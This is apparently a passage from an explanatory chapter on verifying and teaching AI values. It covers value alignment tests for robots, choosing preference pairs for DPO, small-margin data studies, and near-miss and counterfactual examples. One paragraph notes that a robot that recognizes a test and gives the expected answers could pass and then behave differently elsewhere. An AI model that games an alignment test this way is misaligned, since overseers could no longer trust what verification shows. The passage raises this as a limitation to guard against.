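A tester can use the same constraints to check a robot that has already learned its reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this check to a driving test, with a few fixed questions that should work for any robot. The paper calls a robot exactly aligned in an environment if every action it might take there is one of the best under the tester's reward.

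Because the inequalities from inverse reinforcement learning allow ties between right and wrong actions, Brown and colleagues make them strict. The result is the aligned reward polytope, the set of weights w′ for which

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every other action b. Here μ has the same meaning as before, with the tester as the expert. For the six-cell grid, the polytope contains all weights with w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. A robot that reports −1 for white and −3 for grey passes, and one that reports −1 and −2 does not. The tester doesn't have to work out what either robot would do.

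Passing the test guarantees alignment, but an aligned robot can still fail. If the tester considers two actions equally good, the robot may always take one of them but rank the other below a bad action. It would fail the test without ever doing anything wrong.

If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask how it scores individual states. With k features, k well-chosen states are enough. The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers. In a grid where the robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two such questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than in water.

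Watching the robot's actions can't give the same certainty, because a robot that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well every time the tester watches. A robot that takes a wrong action 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 checks. More checks lower this chance but never bring it to zero. Even if the robot always maximizes some reward, a correct action shows only that no other action would earn it more. A wrong action might earn the same reward, and the robot could choose it next time.

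Tests based on actions can still be useful. Brown and colleagues turned SCOT's teaching sets into tests by hiding the expert's actions and asking the robot what it would do. In random grids, this was the most accurate of three such tests. It occasionally passed a misaligned robot but made no other mistakes.

They also built tests for a driving simulation, where they didn't know the tester's reward and had to estimate it from answers to comparisons. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the person had answered. In a pilot study where the researchers answered the comparisons themselves, accuracy reached 72 percent. That figure is rough because they judged whether each reward function was aligned by looking at a single route.

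### Two environments for an infinite family

Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two environments. A robot that passes in both is guaranteed to lose at most ε in every environment with the same states and reward, whatever effects the robot's actions have there.

To build them, the tester rescales her reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay forever or gamble. The gamble takes it to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst, where it then remains. For a state that scores 0.6, staying is exactly as good as a gamble with α = 0.6. The tester sets every α slightly below the state's score in one environment, so the robot should always stay, and slightly above it in the other, so the robot should always gamble. A robot that does both must score each state between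 its two values of α.

The distance from the true score is ε(1 − γ)/2. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 1, the distance is 0.05, and the two values for the example are 0.55 and 0.65. An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to at most 0.5 over time. The best behavior can therefore look up to 0.5 worse to the robot than it is, and another behavior up to 0.5 better, so the robot loses at most 1 by choosing wrongly. If γ is closer to 1, the two values have to be closer together.

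These gambles bound each score from above and below, just as 619 and 620 bounded the refusal threshold. The tester needs only two environments because she already knows the scores, but the robot has to say what it would do in every state of both. With 1,000 states, that means checking 1,996 choices. In an earlier method by Amin and Singh, a learner that doesn't know the scores has to search for them, and the number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

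The theorem also needs an exception that Brown and colleagues do not mention. Their proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest scores, which is zero if the robot scores every state equally. Such a robot could pass by luck, because staying and gambling score the same.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is rational, meaning that it always maximizes the same reward function. This lets the tester draw conclusions about ordinary environments from the robot's choices in artificial ones. A robot that follows habits, or that recognizes the test and gives the expected answers, could pass and then behave differently elsewhere.

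Unlike the two-environment test, the aligned reward polytope requires the reward to be linear. It also requires the robot and the tester to share the same features. Brown and colleagues consider these their biggest assumptions, but point out that the features can be as complex as necessary and may even come from a neural network. Other researchers have developed robots that detect when their features can't explain what a person wants and then ask for help. But a test can only cover features that vary in it. If the delivery robot's reward also depends on parcel color, and every parcel in the test is brown, passing doesn't show how the robot will treat a red one.

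## Which pairs of answers to have people compare

Language model developers collect many preference pairs. A model can easily write more answers, but labels are expensive, so the teacher has to decide which pairs are worth labeling. People sometimes label pairs wrongly, so a comparison shifts the learner's estimate of the reward without ruling out any possible reward with certainty. If people never made mistakes, each label would be a firm constraint on the reward, as in the previous section.

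### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

The usual model of noisy comparisons dates from 1952 and takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer y a score r(y). The margin of a pair is the difference between the two scores, and

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

At a margin of 0, people choose each answer half the time. At a margin of 2, they choose the better one 88 percent of the time, and at a margin of 4, 98 percent. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

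In the older way of using such labels, developers first fit a reward function to them and then train the model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward function. Both methods look for the model that maximizes

(average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The best model under this formula takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Working backwards, anyone can read a reward off the model's own probabilities:

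implicit reward of y = β × log(probability of y now / probability of y at the start).

The rescaling adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. DPO puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the language model to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For each pair, it reduces

loss = −log σ(implicit reward of the preferred answer − implicit reward of the rejected answer).

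Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio between them shifts by a factor of 4, so the implicit margin is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the model predicts that people choose the preferred answer 53 percent of the time. To predict 88 percent, the ratio has to shift by a factor of almost 500 million. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a shift of about 10 percent at each of 200 words is enough.

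### What one comparison teaches

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(y), and let d be the difference between the two answers' features. The margin is then w · d. Changing the weights by a small amount t in direction v changes the margin by t(v · d). The probability p that people choose A changes by p(1 − p) times as much, because p(1 − p) is the slope of σ.

A single label is also noisy, and its variance is p(1 − p) too. Statisticians measure the information in an observation by squaring the rate at which its expected value changes and dividing by its variance. For one comparison, this gives

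information about direction v = [p(1 − p)(v · d)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(v · d)².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. The other factor is the squared difference between the answers, counting only features the model can use.

For example, suppose the features are detail and caution, and people give each a weight of 1. The teacher wants to find out how people trade one against the other, so v points toward more detail and less caution.

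| Pair | Difference in detail | Difference in caution | Margin | Information about the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer, cautious answer | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Two near-copies | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Very detailed answer, slightly more cautious answer | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Good answer, answer worse in both respects | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The top two pairs are both close calls, but one label on the unlike answers gives as much information as 900 labels on the near-copies. The very detailed answer differs from its rival along the trade-off just as much as the detailed answer does, but people nearly always prefer the very detailed answer to its rival, so a label on that pair gives about a fourteenth as much information as a label on the detailed answer and its rival.

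A close call can't show how strongly people care about detail and caution overall, because doubling both weights would leave its margin at zero. The best pairs for measuring this have a margin of about 2.4, where people choose the better answer 92 percent of the time.

### Designing a whole set of comparisons

A teacher with a fixed number of labels also has to avoid asking the same thing repeatedly. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats choosing pairs as a problem of experimental design. The starting model writes a large pool of answers to each prompt, and any two answers to the same prompt form a candidate pair. A design D gives each candidate pair a probability. The teacher draws n pairs from D, has people label them, and trains the model on them with DPO. The best design produces the trained model with the highest reward minus a penalty for moving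 away from the starting model.

The effect of the design depends on an information matrix, Σ, which averages the squared feature differences over the pairs in D. A second matrix, I, records how much the model's answer probabilities depend on each direction. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most

(a constant / n) × trace(I Σ⁻¹).

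They also prove a lower bound of the same form. Any method of learning from those labels has a shortfall, averaged over the possible reward functions, of at least β/(2n) times the average of this trace. The two bounds differ only in their constants, so a teacher can compare designs by the trace alone.

In simple cases, the trace is a sum over directions, where each term is how much the behavior depends on that direction divided by how much the comparisons reveal about it. Suppose the behavior depends four times as much on detail as on caution, and every available pair differs in only one of them. If the teacher splits her labels evenly, the total is 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. If two thirds of the labels go to detail, the total is 6 + 3 = 9, the lowest possible. If all of them go to detail, the total is infinite because the comparisons reveal nothing about caution.

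The matrix Σ leaves out p(1 − p), the variance of each label. Han and colleagues replace this variance with its maximum, 0.25, and the constants in their bounds account for the difference. Their criterion therefore favors pairs of answers with different features, but not pairs where the choice is close. This makes it practical, because a teacher can compute feature differences before anyone has labeled a pair, but would need to know the rewards to compute the margins. The matrix I depends on the best model, which is also unknown, but Han and colleagues prove that the starting model is a good substitute if the two are close enough.

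In simulations where the theory's assumptions hold, designs based on the starting model did almost as well as designs based on the true reward. The worst method picked answers in proportion to their probability under the starting model, which is roughly what developers do when they sample two answers for people to compare. In one simulation with 200 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and 12 features, the new design's shortfall was 4 to 44 percent smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method. It was 58 to 61 percent smaller than that of ActiveDPO, which picks pairs using the model's current estimates.

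Han and colleagues then trained real language models. GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, learned to write positive film reviews from the IMDb dataset. In one test, the method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts that each had two answers. In another, it chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each of 175 prompts with eight answers. In both tests, models trained on the designed sets wrote more positive reviews at the same distance from the starting model. Han and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 500 test prompts, and models trained on the designed sets won more often at both sizes and at all three levels of randomness in the model's answers. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give numbers for them.

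The film-review test with eight answers matches the theory most closely, because Anthropic-HH has only one pair per prompt and so leaves no choice of which answers to compare. The baselines were also weak, since they took the first pairs in the pool or the first two answers to each prompt. A random sample should do about as well as that, but random sampling can be a stronger baseline than it seems. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares it with an uncertainty-based method during DPO training with newer models. The uncertainty-based method had trouble doing better with the same number of labels.

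### Should small-margin pairs stay in the training set?

Many developers start with a labeled dataset and must decide which pairs to keep. The information formula seems to favor pairs with small margins, but experiments don't consistently support this.

Gao, Li and colleagues found that difficult pairs make models worse (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025). But Qi, Xu and Jin got better results by training on only the most difficult pairs (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, 2025). Pang, Zhu and colleagues say the value of such pairs depends on the training method (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026).

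| Study | Which pairs count as most difficult | Models trained | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Those with the highest DPO loss under models trained on the other half of the data | Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Dropping the hardest 40 to 50 percent |
| Qi and colleagues | Those with the lowest implicit margin under a separate model that has already had preference training | A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B; Gemma-2-2B as a reward model | Keeping only the hardest 10 to 15 percent |
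| Pang and colleagues | Those with the smallest gap between the quality ratings of the two answers | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B | DPO on the other pairs, then ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers of the hardest |

All three studies used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which a language model rated the answers. They also used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The studies used different judge models, so win rates are comparable only within a study.

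When Gao and colleagues dropped the harder half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5 to 28.9 percent, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5 to 25.3. On a smaller dataset, Argilla-7K, keeping 64 percent of the data worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 81 percent for one with 14 billion. They conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. But many of the difficult pairs involve mathematics, and filtering them out lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 30.4 with ordinary DPO to 14.5, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 brought the score back up to 28.6.

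Qi and colleagues kept only the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback and got a win rate of 19.5 percent, compared with 16.8 for the full dataset and 17.5 for a random tenth. On three other datasets, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. These gains are much smaller than those of Gao and colleagues. A random tenth also beat the full dataset in three of the four cases, so part of the improvement over the full dataset came from training on less data.

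#### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues use equivalent measures, because the DPO loss is −log σ(implicit margin), which rises whenever the margin falls. Both measures would rank the pairs in the same order if the same model computed them, and Qi and colleagues would be keeping the pairs that Gao and colleagues throw away.

The choice of scoring model probably doesn't explain the conflict either. Qi and colleagues tried three scoring models, and the reward models trained on each one's selections were 74.9 to 75.9 percent accurate on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the right answer. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between the implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

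Gao and colleagues compared the easier half of the pairs with the full set, while Qi and colleagues compared the hardest tenth with the full set and with other tenths. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of Gao and colleagues' method, which reached only 15.7 percent on UltraFeedback, but they limited it to a tenth of the data. Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as a search for large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the original.

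Neither measure selects for close calls. An implicit margin is negative when the scoring model rates the answer marked as worse above the other. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs where the model most strongly contradicts the label come first and the close calls come later. The hardest tenth contains only pairs with negative margins if more than a tenth of all pairs have them. Their theoretical argument, that uncertainty is greatest when the margin is zero, supports a different selection from the one they tested.

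A pair can have a low implicit margin because its label is wrong, because the answers are about equally good, or because the model hasn't yet learned a difference that people see clearly. Only the last kind is obviously worth keeping. Gao and colleagues found wrong labels among the hardest pairs, but reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent didn't help, so most of those labels were probably right. In Qi and colleagues' tests on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, a reward model trained on the hardest 5 percent of pairs was 62.8 percent accurate, compared with 70.6 percent for the hardest 10 percent and 70.1 percent for the full dataset. The 5 percent subset probably wasn't too small, because it has about 19,000 pairs, and 6,000 of the hardest pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3 percent. More likely, the hardest pairs in SHP are bad examples and the next hardest are useful.

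A developer needs a second measure of each pair to separate these cases. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compare the model's implicit margin with an explicit margin, which comes from outside the model. They select the pairs whose implicit margin is furthest below the explicit one, because the difference between those answers is clear but the model has yet to learn it. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs selected by either margin alone. The two margins often disagree. In *Less is More*, some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit margins.

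Pang and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with the others, because a small gap in ratings picks out different pairs than other measures of difficulty do. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps hardly differed between their easy and difficult pairs, though Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between the gap and the DPO loss. Different definitions of difficulty can therefore explain why a pair is difficult in one study and easy in another, but they mostly don't explain why some results favor dropping low-margin pairs and others favor keeping them. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on equal-sized sets from each level of difficulty, using a single model to score all the pairs.

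#### The effect of the training method

Pang and colleagues ran this kind of test on rating gaps, training Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap levels. The model did worse as the gap got smaller. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) looks for large gaps before the answers are labeled. It pairs an answer that is probably very good with one that is probably very bad, on the hypothesis that the difference in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

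DPO can go wrong on close pairs because its loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other. The loss falls even if the preferred answer becomes half as likely, as long as the rejected one becomes a quarter as likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a particular risk when the two answers share most of their words.

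Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, avoids this by using DPO only on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. For the other 7,387 pairs, it trains the model to produce the preferred answer without using the rejected one. Llama-3-8B's win rate was 36.7 percent with MixDPO, 30.4 with Gao and colleagues' method and 16.8 with ordinary DPO. When corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, the win rates were 14.4, 8.9 and 9.4 percent.

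These results support using close pairs differently, with some reservations. Training on the preferred answers from close pairs, rather than dropping those pairs, mainly improved the length-corrected win rate. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the same model scored lower with MixDPO (16.6 percent) than with ordinary DPO (20.4 percent). Performance also depends heavily on the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, so that about half the pairs got the alternative treatment, the win rate fell to 2.6 percent.

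It's also unclear whether likelihood displacement is why close pairs did badly under DPO. Answers with smaller rating gaps tended to differ more in meaning, as measured by an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. Pang and colleagues suspect that the embedding model is inaccurate. But if the measurement is right, many of the close pairs contained answers that were similar in quality but different in meaning, and these should be the informative kind.

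The labels may explain this. In the Bradley-Terry model, a close call is informative because many people's choices together show how they trade one quality against another. UltraFeedback labels the higher-rated answer as preferred, so a rater's quirk can decide a near-tie. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, where the label is arbitrary. This lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 10.2 percent to between 6 and 8 percent, while Mistral-7B improved slightly from a very low starting point.

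### Close in quality or close to a line

A pair can also be close in a sense that none of these measures captures. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about someone else's order, and two answers are the same word for word, except that one includes the other person's home address. The texts are nearly identical, but only one crosses an important boundary, and people who know the shop's rules would almost always prefer the one without the address. A brief answer and a detailed one that both withhold the address may be equally good, so choosing between them is a close call, but the choice reflects taste in length and gives no information about privacy.

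A learner that doesn't know the privacy rule gains more from a label on the address pair than from one on the brief and detailed pair. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two rules, and people would choose the answer with the address 98 percent of the time under one rule and 2 percent of the time under the other. A single label on the address pair then supplies 0.86 of the one bit needed to decide between the rules, while a label on the brief and detailed pair supplies none, since both rules predict the same choices. The information formula gives the brief and detailed pair a higher value because its margin is near zero and its answers differ more. But the formula calculates p from the true reward, so it measures how much a label refines an estimate that is already nearly right.

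Pairs like the one with the address work like contrast pairs, except that the answer changes instead of the input. Developers can also change the prompt, as they do with paired prompts for teaching refusal. Automatic selection may overlook pairs that differ only slightly in the answer. On Anthropic-HH, Han and colleagues summarize each answer in 128 numbers taken from the model's internal state, and adding an address might barely change those numbers. A method that looks for large differences would then treat the two answers as near-copies. DPO may also handle such pairs badly, because almost any change to the model that makes the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Training only on the preferred answer avoids that problem but removes the contrast that shows the model where the boundary is.

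AlpacaEval 2 measures which answers a judge prefers overall, so it can't show whether comparing answers on opposite sides of a line teaches a model where the line is. The reward models that Qi and colleagues trained give some indirect evidence. For all four datasets, models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs were more accurate on RewardBench's safety questions than models trained on the full dataset (by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points) or on a random tenth (by 2.5 to 6.6 points). Their overall accuracy was higher than that of models trained on the full dataset in only one of the four cases. Difficult pairs may therefore be more useful for teaching safety distinctions than for teaching general quality, but Qi and colleagues didn't check how many of the selected pairs had answers on opposite sides of a safety rule.

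## Near misses and minimal edits written by people

Automatic selection can overlook a pair of examples that differ in one decisive detail, but a person who knows the rule can write such a pair on purpose. Experiments suggest that people rarely do so unless asked.

### Teachers without instructions

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up photographs one at a time and told the robot the label, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing. The two photographs on either side of the cut-off would have been enough to teach a learner that knew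 the scale.

Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. They used about eight photographs on average. Fourteen people began with clear examples of both kinds and then tended to move toward the boundary, and another fourteen moved along the scale from one end toward the other. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could explain their choices in their own words, and they may have thought the explanation made other examples unnecessary.

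Most participants explained that they wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues argue that this is sensible if the learner might be considering many features. Suppose each object has d features with values from 0 to 1, and the right rule is a cut-off of 0.5 on the first one. The learner picks at random from all the cut-offs, on any feature, that fit the examples. The teacher shows a graspable object with value a on the first feature and another object, not graspable, with value b. The fitting cut-offs on the first feature fill an interval of length a − b, and those on the other features fill intervals with a total length of c. A cut-off on a wrong feature is no better than guessing, so the learner's expected error is

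[(a − 0.5)² + (0.5 − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)].

If the two objects differ at random on the other features, c averages (d − 1)/3, which is 3 for ten features. A pair right at the boundary leaves an error of 50 percent, because almost every cut-off that fits the pair is on a wrong feature. The best pair, at 0.94 and 0.06, reduces the error to 44 percent. Further examples quickly eliminate the wrong features, since the labels are unlikely to match an irrelevant feature by chance. The teacher should therefore move later pairs closer to the boundary, and by the fourth pair the best values are roughly 0.61 and 0.39.

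The formula also implies that the boundary is the best place to start if the two examples match on every other feature, because c is then zero. Two versions of the same text can match this way, unlike photographs of different objects.

The participants may not have reasoned this way, even unconsciously. Patil and colleagues found that people learn some boundaries better from clear cases, so the participants may have taught the robot as they would teach a person.

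### What instructions and practice change

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked people to teach a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had brows with raised outer ends and a downturned mouth. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each. The rule was a conjunction, like the records office's policy, and required particular values for two, four or eight of the features. The robot kept every rule that fit the examples.

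Half of the 160 participants received step-by-step instructions for the method that taught the clerk. The method starts with two angry faces that differ on every irrelevant feature, then moves to faces that each have one relevant feature wrong.

| | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who narrowed the rules to one | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Teachers who did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
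| Learner's average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Almost half of the instructed teachers still failed. They usually got the angry faces right but had trouble with the others, because they had to restore one feature before changing the next and remember which ones they had already changed. Many didn't notice their mistakes, since 57 of the 80 reported no problems but only 17 had followed the instructions perfectly. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples, or a learner that sees the two angry faces and then asks about each feature.

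More general advice, to show faces that were almost angry, also helped, but less. People didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.

In another experiment, people chose photographs to teach a learner to tell polar bears from other animals by color. Those advised to pick confusing photographs chose more animals in snow, which are hard cases for this learner. They also chose a panda, which resembles a polar bear to people but wasn't close to the boundary in the colors the learner used. So an example that a teacher thinks is near the boundary may not be near it for the learner.

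Practice with feedback may improve teaching on new tasks too. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 people scored eight movements of a robot arm, and the robot learned from their scores. Half practiced with the ideal score displayed next to their own. Their scoring error fell by 83 percent on the task they practiced and by 64 percent on a new one, while the other group did not improve significantly. The robot's movements became 89 percent more accurate on the practiced task. The 70 percent improvement on the new task was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The researchers chose which movements people scored, so the study doesn't show whether practice helps people choose better examples.

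### Near misses, edited reviews and contrast sets

For one task, Cakmak and Thomaz advised people to show "near-misses". The term comes from Patrick Winston, who in 1970 described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks. A near miss is an arrangement that fails to be an arch for a single reason, such as its two pillars touching. The program could compare it with a real arch and infer that the pillars must stand apart.

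Language researchers later applied the same idea to text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Counterfactually augmented data combines original examples with edited copies like this one.

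The edited copies can stop a model from relying on irrelevant words. In the original data, "romantic" was more common in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and simple classifiers used both words to predict the label. The editors left these words alone, so each appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review and no longer predicted the label.

A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews correctly classified about 80 percent of new original reviews but only 51 percent of edited ones, which is about as good as guessing. After training on the edited copies as well, it correctly classified about 84 percent of the original reviews and 87 percent of the edited ones. The next table shows results for BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on two datasets of equal size.

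| Test | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 originals and their edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The last three rows are the best evidence that the edits taught something general, because those texts came from other sources and nobody had edited them.

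Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits for testing instead. Researchers who knew ten existing datasets well made small changes to test items, usually so that the right answer changed. The edited versions of one item form a contrast set. Strong models of the time scored 5 to 26 percentage points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 84.2 percent, while people did almost equally well on both versions.

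One model's task was to identify which word a phrase describes. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The model got both versions right in only 17.3 percent of the contrast sets. It mostly made the same choice whatever the phrase contained, and an ordinary test would probably not have revealed this.

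Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can only show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place. A model that passes may still be wrong about nearby inputs that the editors didn't write.

### Why minimal edits can mislead a model

Edits were less useful for training on natural language inference, where a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second one follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared models trained on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, with models trained on 8,300 ordinary ones. Both did equally well on texts from other sources, and better than models trained only on the 1,700 originals from which the edits were made. Ordinary examples probably take no longer to write than edited ones.

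On one test, training on the edited examples made the model worse. The test added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair, a phrase that contains a negation but doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Models already tended to associate negation with contradiction, and the edits may have strengthened that association.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. Suppose the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor turns this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, so the model can learn to ignore the number of children. It may then miss the contradiction when the second sentence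 mentions three children. The edits to film reviews taught models to ignore "horror" in the same way, but that word was in fact irrelevant to the label.

A learner that keeps every rule consistent with its examples would not make this mistake. If the records office never showed its clerk a refusal for missing consent, a clerk who learned this way would remain unsure whether consent was necessary. A model that weighs features by how well they predict the label may instead treat consent as irrelevant.

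Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, edits are worse than no edits when the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the relevant signal. They also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sets of 1,400 examples, using one kind of edit in each set. The table shows its accuracy on three kinds of edited test items.

| Training examples | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
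|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on either inserted words or replaced words helped with that kind of edit but hurt with the other two kinds. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, hurt less. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, though, training on replaced words helped with every kind of edit tested. Joshi and He also found that including more kinds of edits, without adding examples, raised accuracy on data from other sources.

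A teacher could get more variety by having several people edit the same text. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two editors, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. The researchers kept one version at random, which discarded much of this variety. Looser edits may also work better than minimal ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a program made looser changes to film reviews, and models trained on the results beat models trained on people's edits in most tests on data from other sources.

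All these results come from small models that learned a task from a few thousand examples. Current models can already distinguish two children from three, so they are less likely to lose such a distinction. The risk is probably greater for rules a model can't have learned already, such as a company's own refund policy.

### Varying a legal case one fact at a time

Lawyers often test a rule by changing one fact in a settled case and asking whether the verdict would change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes an OpenAI-funded project at the University of Washington that applies this method to AI.

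The researchers started with cases such as a question from an online forum about legal strategy for a mobile game company. They wrote five kinds of response, from a warning that the request violated content policy to a specific answer with facts. Legal experts discussed which response they preferred and what would have changed their minds, such as learning that many players were minors. A language model then wrote new versions of the case that varied these facts, and members of the public judged an AI's responses to them. If people accept the specific answer when the players are 18 but not when they are 17, those two cases mark the boundary as precisely as 619 and 620 marked the refusal threshold.

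The project had not yet used its cases to train a model when Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024, so the essay offers no experimental evidence that the method works. (Caputo has since begun working with the team.)

Part of the appeal is that people can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". But the agreed verdicts may fit more than one rule. Suppose two people want stricter treatment of games for minors, one because minors can't sign contracts and the other because minors are easily drawn into overspending. They agree about players of 17 and 18 but may disagree about an adult with a gambling problem.

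Caputo mainly objects that experts choose which facts to vary. As Sunstein acknowledges, any two cases are alike in countless ways, and a model gets no guidance about facts that were never varied. People who edit reviews face the same limitation. Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles and that a language model generate varied cases to test them, including cases where the principles conflict. This would bring in more points of view, but a person or a model would still have to select the facts. Caputo also accepts that covering nearly every possibility is impractical.

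### When people disagree about the boundary

People are also most likely to disagree about boundary cases. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Caputo discusses, argued that many rules have a clear core and a vague edge, and that the cases that reach court often lie at the edge. If people can't agree on how to label a case, it is hard to see how it could teach a model where the boundary is.

Developers often discard examples with low agreement among labelers. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that this removes the cases that reveal a conflict of values. Suppose three people would start refusing requests at risk scores of 600, 620 and 640, so they disagree about every score from 600 to 639. If the developer drops those scores, the closest remaining examples are 599 with "answer" and 640 with "refuse", and any of the 41 thresholds from 600 to 640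 still fits. A majority vote would give a single threshold of 620, but the model would then treat 619 and 620 as settled cases, although one of the three people disagrees about each.

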